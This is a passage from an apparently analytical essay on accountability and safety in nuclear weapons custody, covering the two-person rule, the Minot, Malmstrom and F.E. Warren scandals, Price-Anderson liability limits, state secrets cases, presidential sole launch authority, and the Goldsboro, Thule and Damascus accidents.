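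This is the strongest part of the system because it doesn't require anyone to predict who will turn out to be dangerous, and it guards against honest mistakes as well as treachery. But it is vulnerable to common-cause failures, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

In a second invented example, two people check the same step, and each makes an error once in 1,000 checks. If their errors are independent, both will err on the same check once in a million times. But if 5% of each person's errors have a cause that affects both, such as a misleading checklist or a long night shift, both will err about once in 20,000 times, roughly 50 times as often.

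Adding a third person who uses the same misleading checklist would hardly help. Three people who erred independently would all err together once in a billion times, but the shared checklist keeps the rate at about once in 20,000. Making the people less alike would help more, for example by having different instructors train them. The Defense Department does a little of this by not allowing two people to be partners if both hold only interim certification because their background checks are unfinished.

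The two-person rule also assumes that two people won't conspire. Dumas (2001) argued that moving responsibility from individuals to groups does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold bomb material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

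Force can defeat the rule too. The Northern Bank in Belfast had a vault that two managers had to open together. In 2004, thieves took the families of two managers hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part, but a court acquitted him. A background check on either manager could not have prevented the robbery. Other guards and locks would make stealing or launching a nuclear weapon far harder than robbing a bank, but coercing two people may not be much harder than coercing one.

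### Minot, Malmstrom and F.E. Warren

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota had orders to load a B-52 bomber with unarmed cruise missiles bound for retirement. Six of the missiles they loaded had live nuclear warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day, and sat there for hours until ground staff noticed the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew the weapons were missing.

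Several groups of airmen should have checked the missiles, including those who took them out of storage, towed them to the aircraft and loaded them. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the unarmed ones. These failures were probably not independent, since the Air Force's investigation found that staff at both bases had stopped following the procedures properly. A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced the problem to a long decline in the military's attention to its nuclear work.

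The two-person rule gave no protection, because it applies only to weapons that people know are nuclear. Screening did not help much either, since the airmen were not drug users or spies and most would presumably have passed any interview.

The Air Force responded by removing four commanders and decertifying about 65 airmen. In 2008, after the military discovered that it had also mistakenly shipped fuses for nuclear missiles to Taiwan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian head and its top general. Few companies punish failure at such a senior level, and this is fair evidence that custodians are accountable, at least once a failure comes to light.

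The cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana is harder to reconcile with the argument from competence. Missile launch officers there took regular written tests on how to operate their weapons, and some of them texted each other the answers. Investigators discovered the cheating in January 2014 while looking into drug use. Common Dreams (2014) reported that the Air Force had suspended 34 officers, but the number soon rose to 92, about half of the launch officers at the base. Some had cheated, and others had known and said nothing. The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned.

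The officers were apparently competent. When the Air Force retested its launch officers, more than nine in ten met the 90% pass mark. Investigators concluded that commanders had come to treat anything short of a perfect score as a failure and used the scores to decide promotions, so officers who could easily have passed cheated to get 100%.

The test scores had therefore stopped measuring competence. Many of the officers had helped to falsify them, so the scores could not support an argument that launch officers needed little oversight. Officers across half a base had also failed in their duty to report colleagues, because reporting a friend would have ended his career, and perhaps the reporter's own.

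In 2016, the Air Force discovered that airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had been taking LSD, after one airman slipped up on social media. It disciplined 14 people, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing the drug. The Air Force did not accuse them of taking drugs on duty.

Under the programme's rules, a single use of LSD should have disqualified any of them. But the military had dropped LSD from its routine drug tests in 2006 because so few people tested positive. Decertification figures from those years would therefore have looked reassuring whether or not anyone was using LSD.

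### What the services changed

After the Minot incident, the Air Force put its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles under a single new headquarters, Global Strike Command, in 2009. It wanted senior officers whose main job was nuclear weapons, because others had neglected the subject. The cheating at Malmstrom came more than four years later.

The response to the cheating at Malmstrom changed more of the crews' daily work. The Air Force made the written tests pass or fail, so that a perfect score no longer helped anyone's career, and gave missile crews extra pay. Removing the reward for cheating is sensible and more likely to work than lectures on integrity. It also fits Bunn and Sagan's advice to look at what an organisation's incentives actually encourage.

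The Defense Department simplified the Personnel Reliability Program too. In its 2015 manual, it forbade the services to add requirements of their own and told certifying officials to use "common sense judgment" about the whole person. The Air Force later revised its own version, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, to help certifying officials decide more efficiently. There is a good case for simplifying, because rigid rules flag many harmless people, and an airman who expects to lose his post for seeing a counsellor may avoid the counsellor. But the change also gives more discretion to commanders, who were the weak point in several of the cases Abrams described.

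Like his call for outside monitors, some of Abrams' other proposals have not been adopted. He wanted every candidate to undergo a doctor's examination and take a standard psychological test. The manual, including its amendments up to 2022, requires neither.

There is little public evidence on whether the reforms worked. The LSD case at F.E. Warren came to light about two years after the reforms that followed Malmstrom, but it involved guards, who would not have been affected by changes to launch officers' tests. A period without scandals would also prove little, because investigators discovered the cheating during a drug inquiry and the drug ring through a slip on social media.

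The services could learn more by testing the checks. Bunn and Sagan recommend "red teams", staff who look for ways insiders could beat a security system. The same approach would work for honest mistakes. An inspector could send crews a dummy missile with the wrong label and count how many catch the error. If 100 crews handled such a missile and 97 caught the error, commanders would have a rough estimate of how often crews miss a mistake. They would also learn whether the three crews that missed it had the same instructor.

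## To whom the controllers of nuclear weapons answer

The argument for exempting expert operators also depends on their being more accountable than ordinary users. Nuclear custodians answer almost entirely to their own superiors, though they do seem to face harsher penalties than ordinary users. A launch officer who cheats on a test can lose his career, while someone who types a dangerous request into a chatbot usually just gets a refusal.

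A person answers *upward* when he explains himself to the people who give him orders, such as a commander and ultimately the president, and *outward* when he explains himself to people outside the organisation, such as a court, a legislature or the public. Either kind of accountability can mean being punished after an act or needing permission before it.

| | Permission before the act | Punishment after the act |
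|---|---|---|
| Upward | A missile crew may launch only on the president's order | The Air Force removed commanders after the failures at Minot and Malmstrom |
| Outward | A power company needs a licence from the NRC to run a reactor | Residents sue a factory that poisoned their water |

Custodians fit the top row closely. Both examples in the bottom row come from civilian life, because equivalents for nuclear weapons are hard to find. Permission also matters more as the possible harm grows. A fine after a factory fire may teach the owner to be more careful, but after a nuclear war there might be no chance to apply such a lesson.

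Congress is the most important outside check. It pays for the arsenal, the Senate confirms the senior commanders, and GAO can investigate. But members depend heavily on what the Defense Department tells them, and the public even more so. The public learned about the live warheads flown from Minot because officers told the newspaper *Military Times*. In 2017, the Associated Press reported that the department had stopped publishing whether units passed their nuclear inspections, to keep adversaries from learning of weaknesses. That worry is reasonable, but the secrecy leaves voters with little way to tell a well-run missile base from a badly run one.

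### Who would pay for a nuclear accident

For nuclear accidents in the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what injured outsiders can recover in court and sets up insurance to pay them. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains where the money would come from after an accident at a commercial reactor:

1. The owner's insurers pay the first $500 million. The average premium for this cover is about $1.5 million a year per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.
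2. The owners of all 95 covered reactors share any further damage equally, up to $158 million per reactor.
3. A 5% surcharge can raise that to $165.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Congress decides whether anyone pays for the rest.

Suppose an accident at one reactor did $90 billion of damage to the public. Damages from the Fukushima disaster of 2011 have already passed that figure. If the owner had no other reactors, the bill would divide like this:

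| Who pays | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the reactor | $0.17 billion | 0.2% |
| Owner's insurers | $0.5 billion | 0.6% |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion | 17.3% |
| Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | $73.7 billion | 81.9% |

The owner could also spread its payment over more than six years. A company with 20 reactors would pay about $3.3 billion, or 3.7% of the loss.

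Fukushima is an imperfect comparison because three reactors there released radiation at once. The Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion, since each reactor would count separately. The industry would then cover about 53% of a $90 billion loss. A company that owned only those three reactors would pay about $1.5 billion, or 1.7% of the loss.

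The cap gives even a rich owner too little reason to take care, much as a lack of assets does in Shavell's model. The owner has other reasons to be careful. It would lose the reactor in an accident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires it to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage to its own site. But its losses at the plant would be much the same whether the radiation reached a few farms or a city.

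The Price-Anderson Act is better at compensating victims than at deterring owners. After a severe release, an owner must waive most of its legal defences, so victims have less to prove. During the Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to families who left their homes, and the insurance pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. If owners had unlimited liability instead, a worse accident might bankrupt the owner and leave victims with much less. Commercial reactors at least have an outside regulator to make up for the weak threat of lawsuits.

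The contractors who build nuclear weapons for the Energy Department mostly have neither. The Price-Anderson Act limits their liability to $16.6 billion per accident, and the department promises to pay all of that on their behalf. The *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021) notes that the Act requires this indemnification. If a contractor's mistake did $90 billion of damage, the contractor would pay nothing, the government would pay the first $16.6 billion, and Congress would decide about the rest.

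The Department of Energy (2023) argues that the indemnity protects the public, supports safe practices and has no adequate alternative. The department is probably right that few companies would handle plutonium with unlimited liability. It can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, although a non-profit contractor never has to pay more than its management fee. Employees can face criminal charges for wilful violations. Most of the pressure on a contractor therefore comes from the department as its customer, and the department also wants its warheads delivered on time.

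### Suing the government

The crews who guard and operate nuclear weapons work for the federal government, which has *sovereign immunity*: nobody can sue it without its consent. Congress gave limited consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence roughly as a private employer would be. Victims usually cannot sue the careless employee personally.

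The consent has exceptions for combat in wartime and for policy choices that the law leaves to officials' discretion. People who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada lost their case because of the exception for policy choices. In *Allen v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in 1984 that the government had been negligent towards residents, some of whom had developed cancer. An appeal court overturned his decision in 1987 because officials had discretion over how to run the tests and what to tell the public. In 1990, nearly forty years after the tests began, Congress set up a compensation fund, which helped some of the victims but came far too late to make the tests safer.

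Members of the armed forces face another barrier, because the Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that they cannot sue the government for injuries "incident to service". Courts have applied this rule very broadly. In 2021, Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck was riding his motorcycle home for lunch at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri when a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, turned in front of him and killed him. The driver pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, but lower courts dismissed a suit by Beck's widow, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

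In *Beck v. United States*, Justice Sotomayor (2025) agreed that *Feres* was hard to justify but left it to Congress to change. Congress has considered changing it several times, but in 2019 it instead let the military pay some claims for medical malpractice.

The government's main defence of the doctrine is that lawsuits would draw judges into sensitive military decisions and weaken discipline. This argument has some force when a soldier wants to challenge an order, but very little when a van hits a motorcycle, as Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his dissent in *Beck*. Another defence is that service members and their families already receive disability and death benefits, but these payments do not bring the facts into open court.

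The doctrine matters for nuclear weapons because a handling error is most likely to hurt the crew, who also know best what went wrong. Civilians can still sue over a military accident, but the military usually holds the evidence they need.

### The accident report that the Air Force withheld

On October 6, 1948, an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment, and the aircraft crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

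According to Vinson (1953) in *U.S. v. Reynolds*, the Air Force refused to produce the report. Its senior lawyer swore that it could not do so "without seriously hampering national security", but he offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report so he could check whether it contained secrets. When the government refused again, the judge treated its negligence as proven and awarded damages.

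The Supreme Court reversed that judgment six to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges could not leave control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". The head of the department had to consider the matter personally and make a formal claim, and the court had to decide whether the circumstances justified it. But a judge who saw a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets should not insist on reading the document, even alone. Vinson thought the danger was clear from the aircraft's mission. He also thought the widows could have learned the cause of the crash from the survivors, since nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused it.

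The widows settled for a total of $170,000, according to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*. The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, and a relative of one of the dead men read it in 2000. It mentioned secret equipment but did not describe it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal aid group for journalists. It described negligence, and the Reporters Committee attributes the crash to errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. The Air Force had also failed to make changes to the aircraft that its own technical orders required to prevent engine fires.

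The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. The government argued that papers that look "trivial" today might have been sensitive half a century earlier, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The appeal court rejected the families' claim because they had not shown that anyone committed perjury, according to FindLaw's *Herring v. US* (2005). The Air Force could honestly have meant that technical details of the B-29 were sensitive, although Soviet engineers had already copied the aircraft by 1948.

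Even if everyone at the Air Force acted honestly, no judge read the report before the widows lost their award. Accountability requires someone who can find out the facts, and in this case the operator decided that the court could not. Courts need some privilege of this kind, because a lawsuit should not force the government to publish the design of a weapon, but a judge can read a document in private without publishing it.

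### When one government agency polices another

Even if a government gave its nuclear custodians an outside regulator, the regulator might struggle to control them. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared how well public and private facilities obeyed the same US environmental laws. They chose power plants, hospitals and water utilities because public agencies and private firms do much the same work in them.

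The study's sample included 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011. It also included 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. The study adjusted for differences in the facilities' size or type, past violations, state and local economy.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
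|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

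A public power plant or hospital was only about one percentage point more likely than a private one to be breaking clean air rules in a given year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act.

They attribute the pattern to politics. A private company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public plant may have to persuade politicians to pay for it. A fine on a public agency also comes out of public money, and a regulator cannot credibly threaten to close a city's only water utility. As they put it, the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

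This evidence is only indirect for nuclear weapons. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 64 of the 532 public power plants and hospitals were federal. The federal facilities also broke the rules more often than private ones, but running a hospital is very different from guarding warheads.

The results weaken the case for an exemption because they give no reason to think a public mission makes an operator more law-abiding. They also suggest that fines would do little to deter an air force that pays them with taxpayers' money, so a regulator of custodians would probably need the power to stop work. Privatisation is not an obvious remedy either. David Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that it can reduce accountability, as it has with the Energy Department's indemnified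 contractors.

### Civilian control and rule by experts

If outsiders have so little control over the custodians, much depends on the political leaders above them. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, studied how those leaders keep control. He described the "always/never" dilemma, in which leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order it and never to work otherwise. A measure that helps with one often hurts the other. A missile that a local commander can fire alone can still be used after an attack has destroyed Washington, but it also lets that commander start a war.

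Feaver called control *delegative* when leaders leave the weapons with the military and trust its judgement, and *assertive* when they withhold the means of using them. The United States has moved between the two. A civilian agency kept the bombs in the late 1940s, but the military had taken over most of them by the early 1960s. In 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe so that crews could not use them without a code from higher command.

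In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver compared civilian leaders to employers who cannot see everything their employees do. Officers are more likely to "work" as the leaders want, rather than "shirk" by following their own preferences, if the leaders watch them closely and are likely to punish shirking. By this standard, the military controls its nuclear crews tightly, though Malmstrom showed that crews can still deceive their superiors.

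But the standard measures obedience. Feaver holds that civilian leaders have a "right to be wrong", so officers should carry out even a policy they think is foolish. This is a sound principle for a democracy, since the alternative is an army that chooses which policies to follow. It also means that upward accountability protects third parties only as well as the people at the top do.

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Robert Dahl, a democratic theorist at Yale University, argued that decisions about the nuclear arsenal had largely escaped the democratic process. He compared the result to *guardianship*, Plato's idea that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule.

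Dahl thought that guardians would need to know which goals are right as well as how to achieve them, and that the public would have to be able to trust them not to serve their own interests. Nuclear experts have technical knowledge, but a physicist or a general has no special qualification to answer the moral question of how many civilian deaths a threat of retaliation can justify. Their technical knowledge is also limited, because nobody has ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

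Dahl accepted that citizens must leave many decisions to experts. A patient also leaves decisions to a surgeon, but the patient chooses whether to have the operation and can find another surgeon. Citizens who know almost nothing about nuclear policy are in a much weaker position to take their authority back. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl suggested that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens could study a difficult issue for perhaps a year, with expert help, and then announce their choices.

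The usual reply is that secrecy and speed make ordinary democratic control impossible. A public debate about where submarines are would reveal their positions to the enemy. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the time to verify an attack and choose a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, or under ten for newer missiles that manoeuvre around sensors.

Both points are true, but they apply to only some of the decisions. A legislature could not vote during an attack, but it has years to decide how many missiles to build, whether ever to use them first, and how many hours a crew may work. Knowing how many airmen failed a drug test would help an enemy much less than knowing where a submarine is. *Reynolds* is a good reason to let someone other than the operator decide which facts must stay secret.

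### The president's sole authority

Everyone in the US nuclear forces ultimately answers to the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. He would normally consult advisers first, but he does not have to, and neither the defense secretary nor Congress has to agree. Officers at a military command centre check a code to confirm that an order comes from the president, then send it to the crews. Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that this chain of command is supposed to deliver authorised orders and prevent unauthorised launches. AI Frontiers reports that in China, similarly, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a launch.

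The president therefore has more power over nuclear weapons than any other operator but faces fewer checks than a missile mechanic. No certifying official reads his medical records or suspends him while he takes strong painkillers. The 25th Amendment to the US Constitution allows the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet to remove an unfit president from power, but this would take longer than a launch.

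In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The two-person rule would have let Hering stop an unstable partner, but it gave him no way to question a launch order if the president was unstable.

Punishing a president afterwards is difficult too. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court made presidents immune from private lawsuits over their official acts. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), it gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for such acts. Voters and Congress can still remove a president after a launch, although doing so would not reverse it.

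Defenders of sole authority first argue that a president may need to act quickly. If enemy missiles were on their way, a president might have only minutes to respond before they destroyed US missiles on the ground. A second person with a veto might be asleep, unreachable or dead. An enemy who expected this to delay a response might also be more willing to attack, so the veto could make war more likely.

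They also appeal to democracy, since voters elected the president but not the general who might overrule him. A military veto would undermine the civilian control that Feaver describes.

Finally, officers must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the US nuclear forces, confirmed this at a Senate hearing in 2017. But Kehler said he did not know what would happen if he told the president he was not ready to proceed.

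Feaver, who testified at the same hearing, distinguished between the military waking the president to report an attack and the president waking the military to order one. The argument from speed is persuasive in the first case. It is much weaker in the second, because a president who decides to strike first will often have hours or days to ask someone else.

To reduce the risk that the second person can't be reached, a rule could require the agreement of any one of three officials who work in different places. If each were unreachable a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all three would be unreachable a thousandth of the time. An attack on the country could cut off all three at once, so the rule would need an exception for retaliation.

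*The President and the Bomb* (Betts and Waxman 2018) proposed requiring the defense secretary to certify that an order for a nuclear first strike is valid, and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. However, the president could dismiss either official for refusing. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced bills to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war. These bills would give the decision to people the president cannot dismiss, but Congress has not passed them.

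## Accidents that careful crews do not prevent

Nuclear weapons can be dangerous even if their crew is well chosen, well trained and closely watched. Screening and supervision reduce human mistakes, but an accident can also begin with a failing aircraft wing or a poorly designed switch. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how far a good organisation can make up for such faults.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

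The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident at Three Mile Island and decided that the people in the control room were not the main problem. Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, a book first published in 1984, named two features of a system that together make a major accident almost inevitable:

- Complexity: the parts affect each other in ways that no operator can immediately foresee.
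- Tight coupling: once a process has started, there is little time or slack in which to stop it.

A dam is tightly coupled, because nobody can take back released water, but it is simple enough for engineers to foresee most trouble. A university is complex, but its staff can usually wait until the next term to fix mistakes. A reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a control room light led the operators to think it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling water, which was a bad mistake but a reasonable one given what they could see. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow as writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

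Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow pointed to Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the 1986 meltdown.

If Perrow is right, competence can't prevent every accident, because nobody can train for a combination of failures that nobody has imagined. But this isn't obviously an argument for outside regulation, since an inspector could not have imagined the combination either, and Perrow's own advice was to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

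A group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ran such systems and seldom failed. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short deck crowded with fuel, weapons and people. They wrote that nobody on or off the ship can know every task this requires, but that serious accidents are few. The researchers expected the crews to follow procedures strictly but found them flexible. According to APSF (2003), an American foundation for patient safety, decisions move down to the lowest level that can carry them out. For example, a junior sailor who sees a loose tool on the deck can stop a landing.

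The two theories lead to different expectations about an organisation that handles nuclear weapons:

| | High-reliability researchers | Perrow |
|---|---|---|
| Backup devices | One catches what another misses | They add complexity and can hide faults |
| Priorities | Leaders can put safety first | Safety competes with other aims |
| Close calls | The organisation learns from them | Blame and self-interest distort the lessons |
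| Serious accidents | Good organisation can prevent them | Rare, but inevitable in the end |

A clean safety record is consistent with both views, since Perrow also expects long periods without a disaster. Close calls are better evidence because investigators can ask whether a safeguard or luck prevented something worse.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan (1995) searched formerly classified archives for close calls. He examined how US nuclear forces behaved during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, how a bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and what the armed forces learned from such events. The nuclear forces should have supported the optimistic view that careful organisations can prevent accidents, since they had strict discipline, plenty of money and no accidental detonations.

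Sagan found many more close calls than the public knew about. On October 25, 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at air bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wrongly wired and gave the signal to take off. Pilots whose fighters carried nuclear weapons thought that war had begun and headed for the runway, until an officer drove out to stop them.

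The guard and the pilots did their jobs. The danger came from the interaction between a sensible alarm in one state and a wiring fault in another, which is close to what Perrow described.

In a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, Sagan named three limits on how safe such organisations can be. Backup devices in a complex organisation often share hidden weaknesses, failures spread quickly in a tightly coupled one, and people with their own interests hinder an organisation's learning. The third limit bears most on the argument for an exemption, because an organisation that nobody outside inspects can learn only from its own reports.

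Sagan thought the evidence favoured Perrow overall. La Porte and Rochlin objected in 1994 that he had posed a false choice and attacked a straw man. They had described how some organisations achieve good safety records, but had not claimed that good organisation makes accidents impossible.

The objection is fair, but it also limits what defenders of an exemption can conclude from the research. According to Bourrier (2011), the research group decided at the outset which organisations counted as highly reliable, and the label fits very few. A sample chosen for its good record can't show how often careful organisations succeed. Roberts's account in *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the group studied parts of organisations, which did not necessarily represent the whole. Flight operations, for example, are a different task from weapons handling on the same ship.

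Carrier crews also learn from thousands of landings a year, while nuclear crews have never carried out the task they train for. La Porte later listed outside scrutiny among the conditions that keep such organisations reliable, so the carriers are a poor precedent for doing without it.

*1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports the criticism that Perrow blamed accidents too much on technology. If managers' choices also cause accidents, someone with the power to overrule them might prevent a few.

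### Goldsboro, 1961

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the electrical and safety systems of US nuclear weapons, later reconstructed what happened. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, reproduces part of their account. The first bomb went through these steps:

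1. The aircraft twisted as it broke apart, and this pulled out the bomb's arming pin. The pin needed a sideways pull so that nobody could remove it by accident, but a cord ran from it to let the crew arm the bomb from the cockpit.
2. As the bomb fell out of the aircraft, a cable came loose and started its internal power supply.
3. Pressure switches responded to the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
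4. The bomb hit the ground, and a switch that closes on impact sent the signal to fire.
5. The signal stopped at the "ready-safe" switch, which the crew had left on "safe".

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned its ready-safe switch to "armed", but the same shock broke the switch's contacts, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A crash could therefore defeat the type of switch that had saved the first bomb. Wellerstein describes a Sandia training film that mentions some 30 other incidents in which a ready-safe switch operated by accident.

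The film also points out that people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed. This is true, and a high-reliability researcher might read the case that way, since the backup held. But in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, had called the risk of an accidental detonation "negligible", partly because a bomb needed four separate controls to go off. At Goldsboro a single event defeated three of the bomb's four safety devices. This common-cause failure made the four controls much weaker protection than they seemed.

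The decisive fault was in the design. The crew had left the switch in the correct position, and no amount of care with the bombs would have kept the pin in place. The custodians had already noticed the problem with the cords. General Thomas Power, who headed Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber and missile force, had asked in 1959 to replace them, though mainly because he wanted a setup that worked better in operations. A programme to remove the cords was under way when the bomber crashed.

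The public heard about the crash at once but not how close the bomb came to exploding. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told a closed meeting in 1963 that only "the slightest margin of chance" had prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, wrote that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. His memo became public in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. According to a Guardian report quoted in Kelly's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*, the government had meanwhile repeatedly denied that safety flaws in its weapons had ever put Americans' lives at risk.

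### Thule, 1968

Strategic Air Command kept some of its bombers in the air with live bombs so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One of these bombers circled over the radar station at Thule, which was there to detect Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with the station, the bomber's crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it.

The Aviationist's *On This Day in 1968 A B-52 Crashed in Greenland* describes how the accident began on January 21, 1968. Before take-off, a spare pilot put three foam cushions on a heating vent under a seat, and a fourth was added soon after. Hours later, he opened a valve to warm the cabin with hot air from an engine. The cushions caught fire, and the crew could not put them out. Six of the seven men ejected safely. The bomber hit the sea ice near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board.

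The ordinary explosives in the bombs blew up and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. The designers had tried to ensure that a blast starting at one point in the explosive would not set off the nuclear material, and that safeguard worked. But nothing in the design kept the plutonium from spreading if the explosives went off.

Crew error started the fire, and a more careful spare pilot would have put the cushions elsewhere. But fires on aircraft are common enough that planners have to expect them. This one became a nuclear accident because the organisation had decided to fly hydrogen bombs over Greenland every day, so the organisation was more to blame than the pilot. It also had a warning two years earlier, when a bomber on a similar patrol scattered plutonium over the Spanish village of Palomares.

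Sagan was particularly interested in the bomber's purpose, which was to serve as a backup and prevent a false alarm if headquarters lost contact with the radar station. But if the bomber had crashed into the station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it expected to in a Soviet attack.

News of the crash came out within about a day. Denmark, which governed Greenland, officially banned nuclear weapons from its territory, and Danes did not learn until 1995 that their prime minister in 1957 had quietly let the United States keep them at Thule.

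The Pentagon stopped the armed patrols after the crash (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), seven years after Goldsboro. Between then and 1990, no US nuclear weapon scattered plutonium in an accident. Ending the flights probably improved safety more than any improvement in the crews could have.

### Damascus, 1980

In 1980, an underground silo near Damascus, Arkansas, held a Titan II missile with a nuclear warhead. On the evening of September 18, maintenance workers forgot to bring the correct wrench into the silo. They picked up an unauthorised one that had been serving as a doorstop, according to Arkansas Online's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015). Its socket came off, fell about 80 feet and punctured one of the missile's fuel tanks.

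The Air Force evacuated the silo, and about 1,400 people left their homes. The fuel vapour exploded around eight and a half hours after the puncture, killing one airman and injuring 21 others. The blast threw the warhead out of the silo, but its safety devices worked and it did not detonate.

Competence mattered more here than at Goldsboro. The workers started the accident by breaking a clear rule about tools, and the right wrench would probably have prevented it. But people drop things, and the missile's design allowed a dropped socket to cause such a large accident. Nothing shielded the thin tank of explosive fuel from a falling socket, and once the tank was leaking, nobody had a reliable way to stop it.

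In 1978, toxic fumes leaked from the same silo, drifted over a highway and injured four people, according to SlashGear's *How One Accident Blew Up A Nuclear Missile Silo In Arkansas*. After that leak, an outside inspector might well have asked what else could puncture or empty a tank.

Nobody could hide the explosion, which threw flaming debris some 500 feet into the air. But the magazine Fifth Estate reported at the time that Strategic Air Command repeatedly refused to comment on the warhead. Officials therefore told people who lived nearby about the fire but not about the danger that worried them most.

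### Always and never

Hardware designers face the same "always/never" dilemma that Feaver described for political leaders, because every switch that blocks an accidental signal could also jam in a war.

Carl Carlson, a young Sandia physicist, wrote in 1959 that weapon safety was a matter of "playing percentages", because an absolutely safe weapon would be useless. That same year, General Power wrote of finding a "point of balance" between safety and quick reaction. Both were right that safety and readiness conflict. But Power's job was to have bombers ready to attack, and an officer in that position is likely to give more weight to readiness than people who live under the flight path would.

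In March 1968, less than two months after Thule, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints them:

- In normal storage and operation, no more than 1 in a billion over the lifetime of each warhead.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, no more than 1 in a million for each accident or exposure.

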